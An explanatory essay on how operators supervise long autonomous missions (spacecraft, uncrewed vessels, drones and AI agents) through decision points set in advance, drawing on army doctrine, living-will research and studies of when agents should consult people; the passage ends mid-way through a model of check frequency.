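# Supervising autonomous missions through planned decision points, and why those points go out of date

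## What a decision point is and when supervisors rely on it

A decision point is a time, place, event or state, named in advance, at which an autonomous system must consult a person. The idea comes from military staff work. It is useful wherever a machine carries out a long task mostly out of sight, as when a spacecraft flies to another planet, a robot boat maps the seabed, or a software agent works on a program for two days. A *mission* is such a task, lasting anywhere from hours to years, that the system carries out largely without a person directing each action. The *operator* is the person who sets the mission's priorities and answers when the system consults them.

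An operator who relies on decision points leaves most of the mission unwatched but is consulted on a few choices while there is still time to decide. This works only if planners can predict at least roughly where in the mission those choices will arise, but small early errors can grow until the plan no longer matches events.

### Why nobody watches the whole mission

Distance is the most obvious reason. In *Autonomous Systems*, Watson and Scheidt (2005) report that a message could take up to four hours to reach the New Horizons spacecraft at Pluto. A question and its answer could therefore take eight hours while the spacecraft kept moving past the planet, so it had to make some high-level decisions on board. They add that the traditional responses to a fault might be wrong during the flyby. A spacecraft that shuts down and waits for instructions loses little during the years of cruising,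 but during the flyby it could miss its chance to observe the planet.

Undersea vehicles are much closer, but their link to the surface is usually poor, and Watson and Scheidt treat their requirements as the same as those for deep space. The vehicle needs a plan it can modify, an acceptable way to react to anomalies, and a way to coordinate with its human controllers. A poor link is less of a problem for ground robots because, unlike aircraft, they can often stop and wait for an answer.

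Even with a perfect link, a supervisor's attention is limited. For *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles to prepare for a future in which one supervisor runs several vehicles at once, doing work that then took two or three people. They argue that the vehicles will improve, but the supervisor will still have narrow attention, limited memory and a slow way of solving problems one at a time. This part of their case rests on earlier psychology, which the interviews did not test. Adding more automation to monitor the existing automation gives the supervisor one more thing to watch.

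Boredom probably makes supervision harder. In its report on a 2015 workshop about autonomous surface vessels, the Alliance for Coastal Technologies (ACT) described the jobs best suited to these boats as dull, dangerous and dirty, with repetitive survey work as the dull part. Survey work that is too dull for a crew is unlikely to be much more interesting to watch on a screen.

Still, people can watch some long missions continuously. Hurtado's *Autonomous USV completes 38‑day offshore current monitoring campaign in US Gulf* describes a 40-foot uncrewed vessel that worked more than 200 nautical miles offshore while people on land oversaw it around the clock. The US Coast Guard ran six sailing drones on the Great Lakes from April to November 2026, and according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026), human pilots in three time zones controlled them day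 and night. Those operators had a continuous link and enough money for shifts. Watson and Scheidt make a similar point about satellites in low orbit, where direct human control is possible for most purposes but may cost too much. The case for decision points is strongest when a mission lacks a continuous link or enough staff.

### Waypoints, vetoes and stop buttons

A waypoint is a position on a route. Unlike a decision point, it does not require anyone to do anything when the vehicle passes it. In ACT's scheme, a boat with basic autonomy follows a list of waypoints, survey lines and loiter points with no operator interaction, and generally needs to know only its position, its heading and the next point to reach. Planners can make a waypoint a decision point by adding a duty to consult there. Some decision points, such as fuel falling to a given level, have no fixed position.

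The other extreme is to have a person approve every action. Cook and Smallman asked 13 of their experts to sort tasks on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, and illustrated the steps with software that monitors a vehicle's health. At the middle step, the software flags some abnormal readings and the user approves or dismisses them, which is close to what engineers call management by consent. Requiring consent for every action doesn't work on a long mission, because nobody is present throughout to give it.

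One step further along the scale, the software determines which readings matter and the operator has a limited time to overrule it. This is close to management by exception, or a timed veto. It demands less of the operator, but an operator who is asleep or out of contact has in effect agreed. At a decision point, by contrast, the system has to ask the operator. Before the mission, the operator separately chooses the *default action*, which the system takes if no answer comes.

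An emergency stop works in the opposite direction, from the person to the machine. The operator can press it at any moment, for unforeseen reasons. But it only halts the system and does not determine what happens next, and it needs a link that works at that moment. An order to stop would reach a spacecraft at Pluto up to four hours late. A sensible operator wants both a stop button and decision points, since neither can replace the other.

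### Stars on a map

Armies had to solve a version of this problem long before robots existed. A commander cannot attend to everything in a battle, and some options are lost if nobody chooses them in time. Alex (2000), in *Process and Procedure*, a master's thesis at the US Army's staff college, traces formal staff planning to the Prussian army of the 1700s, which used realistic wartime problems for training. American army schools made the method a standard procedure in the early twentieth century. Decision points are part of the modern version of that procedure.

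The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, defines a decision point as a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a particular course of action. A key decision is one that only the commander can make, because it depends on risk, the allocation of forces or the commander's own guidance. The ordinary decisions that subordinates make in carrying out a plan don't count. The guide's examples include committing the reserve, changing the mission, starting a high-risk operation and using up irreplaceable resources.

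Planners look for decision points while drawing up the plan and again while war-gaming it, when they play it through move by move against the enemy's possible reactions. They record the results in two documents. The *decision support template* is a map that marks each decision point with a star and shows how far the forces should have moved by given times and which areas scouts should watch. The *decision support matrix* is a table that lists, for each point, the decision, the conditions that call for it, the action that follows, the unit that acts and the unit that must observe and report. In the sample matrix, the first decision is to commit the reserve, and the condition is that the enemy has crossed a line called Black while the 1st Battalion is at 60% of its combat power.

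Sources differ on how much of the choice planners should make in advance. Alex stresses that a decision point shows when and where a decision is due without dictating what it should be. Byerly, in *Flattening the Decision Cycle in Tactical Units*, agrees, and suggests that commanders have subordinates name three decisions they expect to face and talk them through before the operation. The U.S. Army guide goes further and has the staff prepare one action for each decision. The two views are compatible as long as the commander remains free to refuse the prepared action. But if the staff prepares only one action, the commander can easily end up just accepting or rejecting it.

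A reader commenting on Byerly's article gives the simplest case of the timing rule, in which a unit that must turn left or right at a junction can wait until it gets there to decide. Usually the deadline is earlier, because carrying out a decision takes time. If an event will happen at time *T* and the response takes *R* to carry out, the decision must come no later than *T* − *R*. In Alex's example, *R* is two hours, so the commander must decide while the enemy is still at least two hours from the place where the response will take effect. For a column moving at 15 kilometres an hour, that means at least 30 kilometres away. The U.S. Army guide also allows time to collect and process reports and get them to the commander.

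A commander can also decide too early, before there are good signs that the event will happen, and is then guessing. So the decision has to fall within a window, and that window can close early. If the enemy passes the decision point first, or changes the conditions attached to it, the decision is, in Alex's word, "negated". The part of this window that matters to a supervisor is the *lead time*, the time between consulting the operator and the last moment at which the answer can still change the outcome.

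Alex argues mainly from doctrine. The practical evidence in the thesis is that the units that play the enemy at the Army's training centres plan in this way and succeed. Their success suggests that the method helps, but they also fight repeatedly over the same ground, which must help them predict where decisions will be needed.

In the military matrix, a unit in the field watches for the condition and a commander in radio contact decides. On an autonomous mission, the system itself usually has to recognise the *trigger*, the observable condition that shows a decision point has been reached. If it misses the trigger, the operator may never learn that a decision was needed.

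### Attended, monitored and independent operation

How much a supervisor needs decision points depends on how closely anyone is watching the mission. ACT's workshop report describes a scheme of three levels of supervision for marine vessels, by Val Schmidt of the University of New Hampshire. The scheme treats supervision as separate from the vessel's autonomy and from the dangers of its surroundings. For example, a simple boat may need constant watching in a harbour but very little on a closed lake. Schmidt later wrote a best-practice guide for survey boats (Schmidt 2020, in *Hydrographic Survey with Autonomous Surface Vessels*).

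In *attended* operation, people watch continuously and stand ready to act, which requires constant telemetry (a live stream of data from the vessel). In *monitored* operation, the operator does other work, checks the vessel at regular intervals and relies partly on its alarms. The link must still be good enough for the operator to take over the controls, and the vessel must be close enough for someone to intervene. In *independent* operation, people only review the vessel periodically. The link may be too poor for remote piloting and the vessel too far away for timely help, so it needs a complete mission plan before it leaves.

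ACT gives the example of a 20-foot survey boat ten nautical miles from shore in light traffic. Without warning systems, the boat would probably need attended operation. Once it can log its own condition and warn of low batteries or faulty equipment, an operator who knows the area might move to monitored operation, at a considerably higher risk. The boat still could not report that its propeller was fouled, that it had snagged on fishing gear, or that its navigation system had begun to estimate positions instead of measuring them.

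Attended operation does not need decision points, because a person who is already watching can step in when a choice comes up, though a list of expected choices may still help that person prepare. Monitored operation needs them where a choice could arise and expire between two checks. Independent operation needs them most, unless the operator is content to leave every choice to the plan. ACT's definition relies largely on warnings and alarms to bring the operator in. Alarms work well for faults, but a healthy boat with two good routes ahead would not trigger one, even though the operator may care a great deal which route it takes.

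The right level of supervision can also change during a mission. ACT notes that a vessel whose obstacle avoidance breaks down may need closer supervision to keep the risk the same. Closer supervision is hard to provide for a boat several days' sail away.

### An invented survey vessel

In this invented example, an uncrewed vessel spends 30 days surveying a drifting ice edge. It has satellite contact only once every six hours, so attended operation is impossible, and it is too far out for anyone to reach it in time. It therefore operates independently, with four decision points.

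| Day | Question for the operator | Why the answer cannot wait |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Should the vessel enter the survey area? | Once inside, it is working close to ice |
| 12 | Should it go north or south? | Fuel spent in one direction is gone for the other |
| 18 | Is the fuel margin large enough to carry on as planned? | Every further day of survey uses fuel |
| 24 | Should it run the last leg or head home? | The last leg uses fuel that the trip home may need |

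The vessel will contact shore about 120 times, and the plan requires it to ask a question at only four of those contacts. The contacts are six hours apart. If the vessel reaches a decision point just after one of them, it must wait nearly six hours to send its question. If the operator then needs time to think, the answer goes back at the next contact, six hours later. The choice must therefore stay open for about twelve hours after the vessel reaches the point, and the last six are lead time. Because the triggers here are dates, the vessel can avoid the first wait by asking one contact early, which it could not do if the trigger were an unexpected ice floe.

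The dates come from a forecast, made in port, of where the ice edge will be. According to NASA, winds and ocean currents constantly move, break and deform sea ice, so the edge may be somewhere else by day 12. Other things can also upset such a plan. Sea Technology's *Autonomous Saildrones Conduct Arctic Research* describes a real survey in 2020, in which four uncrewed sailing vessels measured depths along the north coast of Alaska and had to deal with weather, sea ice and equipment failures. In early September, while the vessels were at sea, the project team learned that the subsistence hunting season was starting nearby and worked out a new operating plan with the Alaska Eskimo Whaling Commission.

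## Setting priorities before the mission starts

The survey vessel sends its operator only four questions in 30 days. Between questions, and whenever an answer doesn't arrive, it has to act on priorities the operator wrote down in port. The operator can write these priorities in four main ways, and the choice can change which way the vessel goes, even when the operator's wishes are the same.

### Weights, rankings, limits and purposes

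A *weighted sum* gives each goal a weight for its importance. The software scores every available action on each goal, multiplies the scores by the weights, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. A *strict ranking* compares actions on the most important goal first and uses the second goal only to break a tie. A *hard limit* is a condition that no action may violate, such as a minimum fuel reserve. A *statement of purpose* specifies what the mission is for and leaves the system to choose the means.

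Suppose the operator does not answer on day 12 and the vessel must pick its own route. The operator has named two goals: a safe return (weight 0.8) and coverage of the ice edge (weight 0.2). The figures are invented.

| Route | Chance of a safe return | Share of the ice edge surveyed | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 99% | 40% | 0.87 |
| South | 98% | 90% | 0.96 |
| Through loose ice | 90% | 100% | 0.92 |

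The vessel goes south under the weighted sum but north under a strict ranking that puts safe return first. Going north gives up half the ice edge to raise the chance of a safe return by one percentage point, which may well be smaller than the error in the estimate. The weighted sum would favor north only if the operator put more than 98% of the weight on a safe return.

But with a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can always outweigh a loss on another. If the southern route closed, the sum would rank the route through loose ice, with its one-in-ten chance of losing the vessel, above the safe northern route. An operator who wrote "0.8" in port might be surprised by that ranking. A hard limit fixes this case, since requiring at least a 95% chance of return rules out the ice route. The limit alone doesn't rank the two remaining routes, so the vessel still needs another criterion,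 such as coverage, to choose between them.

Limits also seem to be the easiest form of priority to hand over to an operator. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a US Air Force project on satellites that inspect or dock with other satellites. On its prototype control screen, operators drag safety limits into an order of priority, set their values, and switch them on or off. The limits include a minimum distance from other spacecraft and a ban on pointing sensitive sensors at the Sun. Each limit is a function *h*(*x*) of the satellite's state *x* that must stay at or above zero. For the minimum distance, *h* could be the actual distance minus the minimum. A filter checks every command from the neural network that steers the satellite. In one version, if a command would break a limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest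 command that satisfies every limit.

The team had also hoped to let operators reweight the mission's goals in real time, but the technique was not mature enough. Operators instead choose among networks trained beforehand with different balances of goals, such as one that uses less fuel and one that is more aggressive. The team has not yet tested how well the screen works for operators. It did find that limits are a poor substitute for goals during training. Networks trained with the filter on, and without a penalty for triggering it, came to depend on it in risky situations.

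A statement of purpose can cover cases that nobody scored. If the survey is meant to show whether the ice has retreated past last year's line, a short stretch in the north might be worth more than the whole of the south, but the table would not show this. However, someone has to interpret the statement. Armies often accept this with human subordinates. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British forces to disaster. Yet Devitt expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, with many more options and authorised paths.

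### Eliciting a drone operator's preferences

Few people could readily put a number, such as 0.8, on the weight they give to safety. In *Integrating operators' preferences into decisions of unmanned aerial vehicles*, Khannoussi, Olteanu and colleagues instead ask the operator to choose between pairs of actions before the flight, and infer the weights from those choices. When the drone detects an event such as a breakdown or heavy rain, it selects a high-level action (land, circle, skip a waypoint or return to base) without asking anyone. It compares the actions by the energy they would leave, the risk to the drone, the risk to people and buildings, and the progress of the mission.

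The operator's model contains a weight for each criterion and a few *reference profiles*, which are standards of performance, such as "adequate" and "good", applied in a fixed order. For each action, the software adds up the weights of the criteria on which the action meets the first standard. The action with the highest total ranks first, and the next standard breaks ties.

In the worked example, three criteria have equal weight. An action is adequate if its risk is no worse than high, it leaves at least 35% of the energy and it completes at least 40% of the mission. One action meets all three criteria and ranks first. The other two each fail one criterion, so they tie, and the stricter standard separates them. The operator can easily check why the first action won, because it is the only one with no inadequate score.

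To build the model, the software shows the operator two actions, and the operator chooses the better one or says they have no preference. An optimisation program then finds weights and profiles that fit the answers so far. The software next asks about a pair that the current model rates as equal or nearly equal, because that answer should narrow the possibilities most. With three criteria and two profiles, it took about 48 questions chosen this way to produce a model whose ranking of test actions had a correlation of 0.9 with the true ranking, compared with about 72 questions chosen at random. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

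The "operators" in these tests were randomly generated preference models, which, unlike people, never tire or contradict themselves. For a person, 48 questions is still a long interview. The simulated flights show that the answers affect what the drone does. On a route of nine waypoints, the drone missed photographs at three. With 70% of the weight on completing the mission, it circled back at all three. With equal weights, it did not circle back at two of them, and it skipped one waypoint because of the risk.

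### Changing the objectives during a mission

An operator who is in contact could also adjust the priorities during the mission. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this at MIT with 30 students and researchers. Each participant supervised three simulated aircraft, one of them armed, and a boat. The vehicles searched for hidden targets, tracked them and, when orders allowed, destroyed the hostile ones.

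The participants worked in three groups of ten. One group had a planner with fixed objectives. Another could select one of five objectives at a time: covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. The third could select any combination. A selected objective had a weight of 1 and an unselected one had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected. This in effect put a hard limit inside the weighted sum, so that the planner would never plan an attack without permission. Everyone flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with new orders every five minutes.

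Overall mission performance did not differ significantly between the groups, but awareness did. Both groups with adjustable objectives were better than the fixed group at reclassifying unknown targets when new intelligence came in. Participants who could combine objectives also answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, though one of the two differences fell just short of statistical significance. They rated their performance and confidence highest.

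Choosing one objective at a time worked less well. The group limited to this changed objectives 28.3 times per mission on average, against 12.4 for the group that could combine them. It found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put searching first, but three of its members destroyed a hostile target while the orders prohibited it, which nobody in the other groups did. Three is a small number, and Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was inexperience, training or the design. Still, real orders usually contain several priorities (one set in the experiment put tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying targets third), and an operator whose interface accepts only one has to keep switching.

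Participants in every group found more targets when the orders changed, but some of this benefit may have come from the new orders reminding them what they were trying to do. All of them were also at the controls for the whole 20 minutes, unlike the operator of a month-long survey.

### Instructions for an AI and for a colleague

People usually state priorities for AI agents that work for hours or days in a long written specification. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at one technology company to write two specifications for the same few-month project, one for a human colleague and one for an AI running on the latest models at the time. The participants had 20 minutes for each and then explained their choices in an interview.

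The specifications for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the colleague 175. For the colleague, people mostly described the goal and why it mattered, without saying how to reach it. For the AI, they listed steps, sources and the exact outputs they wanted. They expected the AI to follow instructions literally and miss the point. One engineer worried that an AI told to "use a database" would set up a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a person would pick a simple one. Another said that much of a human's value lay in choosing which requirements to build first.

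Seven participants wrote conditions under which the AI had to check in. A designer asked for a daily report on what it had learned, where it was stuck, what it would do next and whether its thinking had changed. The designer also told it to get in touch at once if it was uncertain. A researcher planning a literature review told the AI to wait for approval of the inclusion criteria before searching, and later to bring her doubtful cases after every five to ten articles. The participants devised these decision points themselves, tying them to the calendar, a stage of the work or the AI's doubt.

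No AI carried out the specifications, so the study shows what experienced users believed an AI needed, but not whether providing it would help. Those beliefs will go out of date as models improve. Petridis and colleagues suspect that rigid instructions written entirely at the start would be especially likely to fail when a project's requirements change.

### Advance control directives

Devitt takes the idea of written instructions furthest, and asks whether they can make a commander morally and legally responsible for what a machine does later, when it is out of reach. Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. It is a form of *pre-authorisation*, which is permission given before the mission for an action under stated conditions. Devitt writes mainly about weapons,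 but also about robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and underwater vehicles that might damage a reef.

1. People are responsible for a decision only if they make it freely, know the circumstances and are capable of acting on their intent.
2. Some machines work at a pace at which nobody can meet those conditions in the moment. Cyber defences act too fast. An undersea patrol is so slow that attention wanes and the overseer stops feeling in charge.
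3. People can be responsible for what they set going much earlier. Someone who plants a garden feels responsible for the harvest six months later.
4. Medicine already has an instrument through which a decision at one time directs other people's actions at a later time, with life and death at stake.
5. So a commander who has had enough time, information, expert advice and practice can sign a directive and answer for what the machine does under it.

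The third premise is weaker than it looks, because feeling responsible for the harvest does not make someone responsible for it. The law partly makes up for this, since it already holds commanders to account for forces they direct from a distance. Devitt also sets a demanding standard for the second half of the argument, that a commander who sees only part of the relevant information has not really chosen, just as a misled patient has not really consented. The directive would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the machine must keep. It should also cover inaction, for example by specifying whether a vessel on a secret patrol should reveal itself to help a stranded boat.

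The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Devitt concedes there is ample evidence that care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, but replies that machines, unlike patients, can be confined to a narrow set of functions.

### The record of living wills

*Enough* (Fagerlin and Schneider, 2004) reviews research on the living will, a document that states in advance which treatments a person would want if unable to decide. It argues that living wills can succeed only if people write them, know what they will want, state it clearly, and get the document to whoever decides, and if that person then follows it. The review found that none of these five conditions held.

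Two of the failures of living wills hardly apply to machines. Only about 18% of Americans had a living will, but an operator can refuse to launch a vessel that has no directive. One team found living wills in only 16% of the hospital charts of patients who had them, but a vessel carries its directive on board.

People may not know in advance what they will want. Across eleven studies, 71% of patients' preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same (range 57% to 89%), while the rest changed, in some cases within two years. Preferences can also depend on how a question is worded. In one study of 201 elderly people, 12% accepted a treatment when it was described negatively and 30% when it was described positively, and 77% changed their minds at least once as the description changed. Wording could also affect how a drone operator answers 48 questions about risk.

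Broad goals may be more stable than treatment choices, though not all of them are. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. At least 80% gave stable ratings of the importance of five goals, including comfort and independence. For the sixth goal, extending life, 61% gave stable ratings, and many of the hardest treatment decisions depend on that goal.

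Priorities are also hard to state clearly. The first living wills were too general to apply, so their designers made them more specific, but then patients couldn't understand everything the forms asked. The next attempt was a "values history", from which doctors were supposed to infer the patient's answers. When Schneider asked people who had signed living wills what the documents contained, the most common answer was that they didn't want to be a vegetable. Operators also have to choose between stating a general purpose that someone must interpret and writing a list of specific instructions that will never be complete.

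Relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' wishes correctly about 70% of the time. In a randomised trial, surrogates who could read the patient's living will did no better than those who could not, and a similar study found no improvement among family doctors. But emergency doctors who had never met the patient predicted better with the document than without it. A machine is more like the emergency doctor than the spouse, so a written directive probably does help it, although the directive would still pass on whatever the operator got wrong.

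The comparison is limited because illness changes what patients want, while most operators are in good health and have missions that last weeks. Their underlying values should change less. They are more likely to leave out something they already care about. The Alaskan survey team probably cared about subsistence hunters before its vessels sailed, but it planned around the hunt only once they were at sea.

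### Rehearsal and revision

The best reply to these objections is that an operator, unlike a dying patient, can rehearse. Devitt wants commanders to work through a mission in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and other experts, before they sign anything. The simulation would slow down a fast mission and speed up a slow one so that a person can follow it. An operator could run the survey vessel's 30-day mission many times in an afternoon, with the ice in a different place each time. An operator who saw the vessel head into loose ice because of the 0.8 weight would correct the weights or add a limit before it sailed. By comparison, in one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, doctors' conversations with patients about advance directives lasted a median of 5.6 minutes.

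Petridis and colleagues suggest something similar for AI agents, a small "test run" of the whole task to reveal obstacles and missing instructions before the real work begins. Neither proposal yet has evidence that rehearsed instructions work better, and a simulation can only include the surprises its builders thought of.

A directive can also change. *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, a review, reports that patients' choices shift with their symptoms, their emotions and their families' influence, and concludes that planning should be a continuing process. People are bad at noticing that their views have changed, so they may not revise a document unless someone asks. The timing of the question also matters. In one study, patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after a stay in hospital and had almost returned to its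 earlier level three to six months later. An operator who rewrites a mission's priorities during a bad storm may similarly regret the change once the weather improves.

In Devitt's scheme, lessons from one operation go into the directive for the next, and the machine cannot depart from what its commander authorised. That may be enough for a patrol of a few hours, but on a 30-day voyage the vessel would still be following the priorities set on day 0. It could use new observations to correct its map of the ice, but it could not learn from them whether the operator still thinks coverage is worth the fuel.

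Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a power of attorney, which names someone to decide when the time comes, because that person will know more than the patient could in advance. A decision point has the same advantage, and the person who answers is also the one whose priorities count. Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider a living will for patients whose situation is plain, whose crisis is close and whose wishes are specific and strong. "Never enter the ice with less than ten days' fuel" is an instruction of that kind, but "Survey the most useful stretch" is too vague, so the vessel should request a decision about it if it can.

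## Choosing where the system must consult

Written priorities leave some choices open, and the planner has to decide where in the mission the system should ask about them. The work has five steps:

1. List the choices that could change the outcome enough for the operator to care.
2. Mark the ones that nobody can undo, or can undo only at great cost.
3. For each choice, find the last moment at which an answer could still change what happens.
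4. Subtract the time it takes to reach the operator, explain the question and get an answer back.
5. Pick a trigger that the system can observe by then.

### Which choices belong on the list

People who know the work are a good source for the list of decision points. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a system of drones, designed with help from emergency responders, that search a river for someone in trouble. When a drone finds a victim, it compares arrival times to decide whether to call a second drone with a flotation device or keep filming until the rescue boat arrives. But a person watching the video can see whether the victim is conscious, hidden under branches or already safe on a rock. The choice belongs on the list because a person may have information that the drone lacks.

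Routine safety behaviour can also warrant consultation. A drone with a low battery normally flies home. Agrawal and colleagues discussed a different rule with the US Navy for cases where a sailor is lost overboard. If no other drone or rescue unit is nearby, the drone stays with the victim, lands in the water when its battery runs out and serves as a beacon. An operator might have good reasons to overrule either behaviour.

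*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein, 2015) provides a useful test for the second step. A system has reached a *dead end* when it can no longer achieve its goal even with human help, like a Mars rover with a flat battery and no way to recharge it. Until then, it is in a *live state*. A choice that could take the system from a live state to a dead end deserves a decision point, even when the system is probably right.

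*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) recommends checks for AI agents before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, and when an action affects people other than the user. A check after a payment or a sent message comes too late. Planners will find few published examples to copy. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only 6 clearly showed where the checks were, while 40 clearly showed how the agents used their tools. Developers may place checks carefully without publishing the details.

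### The last moment for an answer

Sometimes an answer is useful only until a definite moment, such as when the agent sends an email. Often it loses value gradually. After sailing north for a day, the survey vessel can still turn south, but with less fuel.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this decline for AI agents. They removed a piece of information from an agent's instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the full task should take. The missing piece was sometimes the goal, such as what the agent should deliver, and sometimes an input, such as which data to use. The clearest results came from short tasks of 6 to 20 actions. The figures show how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

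| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the task | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the work depends on each kind of information. Nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal, so a wrong guess about the goal spoils the work from the first action. Only some steps depend on a particular input, and the agent can partly work out that input by exploring.

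The exact percentages shouldn't be carried over to other missions. On code repair tasks, an agent that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for an agent that never learned it. On simulated office tasks, where agents rarely succeeded at all, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference. The models also date from late 2025. But the advice to settle questions of purpose before the start, or very soon after it, seems sound, and the survey vessel's operator should be doing this in port anyway.

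### Subtracting the time to reach and brief the operator

The army's deadline for a decision was *T* − *R*, the time of the event minus the time the response takes. A remote system has to ask earlier than that, because a message takes time *m* each way and the operator needs time *b* to notice the question, understand it and decide:

latest time to ask = *T* − *R* − 2*m* − *b*

For a spacecraft at Pluto, *m* is about four hours. If the operator needs three hours to decide and the spacecraft needs one hour to act, the spacecraft must request a decision at least twelve hours ahead.

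The survey vessel can send and receive only at its contacts, so its planner has to round each deadline back to the previous contact. Suppose the northern and southern routes diverge at a point the vessel will reach at 18:00 on day 12. The vessel needs two hours to load and check a new route, so an answer must arrive by 16:00. Contacts fall at midnight, 06:00, noon and 18:00, which makes noon the last useful one for receiving the answer. The operator can receive the question as late as 06:00 if six hours is enough to answer it, but must have it by midnight if answering takes eight hours, perhaps because an ice analyst has to be consulted.

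Asking at 06:00 gives a lead time of ten hours, but the last four are useless because no contact falls within them. If the noon contact fails, the operator can no longer choose. A careful planner would probably ask at midnight in either case.

Planners can easily set *b* too low. Zilberstein cites research in which drivers who did not look across a curve about five to eight seconds before reaching it failed to slow down enough. Those drivers were already at the wheel, whereas the operator of a month-long survey may be asleep or absorbed in other work.

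A well-prepared question shortens *b*. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a system for scientific AI agents in which a question includes the available choices with a description of each, a recommendation and the facts behind it. The system saves its work before it starts waiting. The survey vessel's question could similarly give the fuel and expected coverage for each route, with the latest ice chart. A recommendation also saves time, but the operator may simply accept it, as with the army staff's single prepared action.

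*LHAW* (2026), which studies AI agents with incomplete instructions, also lists three drawbacks of asking questions: they interrupt the person, delay the work, and reduce trust when the agent asks too many. A choice should stay on the list only if the benefit of the operator's answer is likely to outweigh these drawbacks. This test will usually remove reversible choices that the operator has no special knowledge about.

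### Four kinds of trigger

The last step is to choose the trigger. Planners can use the clock, a position, something that happens outside or something inside the system.

| Trigger | Example for the survey vessel | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Midnight at the start of day 12 | The vessel is ahead of or behind its schedule, so the question comes too late or too early |
| Place | 150 kilometres before the routes part | The vessel takes another route and never gets there |
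| Event | Ice begins to close the southern route | The vessel misses the event or detects it when no lead time is left |
| Internal state | Fuel falls below 40% | The gauge or estimate is wrong, so the vessel asks at the wrong moment or not at all |

A time trigger is easiest for the operator, who knows when to be awake. A place trigger adjusts to the vessel's progress, so if the vessel is a day late, the question also arrives a day late.

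Event triggers work particularly well in software, which can often hold an action until someone answers. In a test from *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a user tells an agent to give Sarah a $500 bonus. Two employees match the name, and the user has given no reason for the payment, so a check blocks it until the agent fills in both details. A second check searches the conversation for the user's explicit approval and blocks the payment again if it finds none. Delaying a bonus does little harm, so the agent can ask at the last moment. But sea ice keeps drifting while a vessel waits for an answer, so the vessel's planner needs an earlier sign of the event, just as the army commander had to decide while the enemy column was still 30 kilometres away.

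Internal triggers depend on how accurately the system assesses itself. In Agrawal and colleagues' river search, a drone with little autonomy requests human confirmation of a sighting once its image software is confident enough that it has found a victim. If the software fails to recognise the victim, the drone sends no request. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that operators reduce a drone's permissions in weather its software wasn't trained for, because the software is likely to be less accurate, but operators can do this only if they know about the weather.

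Planners can combine triggers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an AI agent asks if the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the next action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Because any one condition is enough, a single faulty estimate is less likely to suppress the question, but the agent asks more often. The rule doesn't account for lead time, so a vessel would need to apply it to the actions it expects to take several contacts ahead.

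### How often to check an AI agent's work

The five steps suit a few large choices. An AI agent that fills a shopping cart or edits a picture takes many small steps, and it can redo most of the ones it gets wrong. The planner has to decide how often a person should check. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of saving time.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise existing agents. When a result was wrong, participants mostly read the agent's history from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it repeated the rest of the task. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Participants could take over the controls, but six still didn't know when to look.

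In the model, a task has a known sequence of *N* steps, and each step has its own probability of success. Once a step goes wrong, every later step counts as wrong until someone corrects it. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time to finish the task is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*d* × (*m* − *i*) + *f* + *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) + *V*(*m* − 1)]

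- *c* is the time the user takes to make the check.
- *P* is the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right, which is the product of their success probabilities.
- *V*(*j*) is the expected time for the rest of the task after step *j*, with the best choice of later checks.
- *Q*(*m*) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one. The sum Σ runs over every step from *i* + 1 to *j*.
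- *d* × (*m* − *i*) is the diagnosis, in which the user inspects one step after another until the first wrong one.
- *f* is the time to tell the agent what to do differently.
- *r* × (*j* − *m* + 1) is the time the agent takes to redo step *m* and everything after it up to step *j*.
- *V*(*m* − 1) is the expected time to finish from the last good step. It is there because the repeated steps can fail again and need checking.

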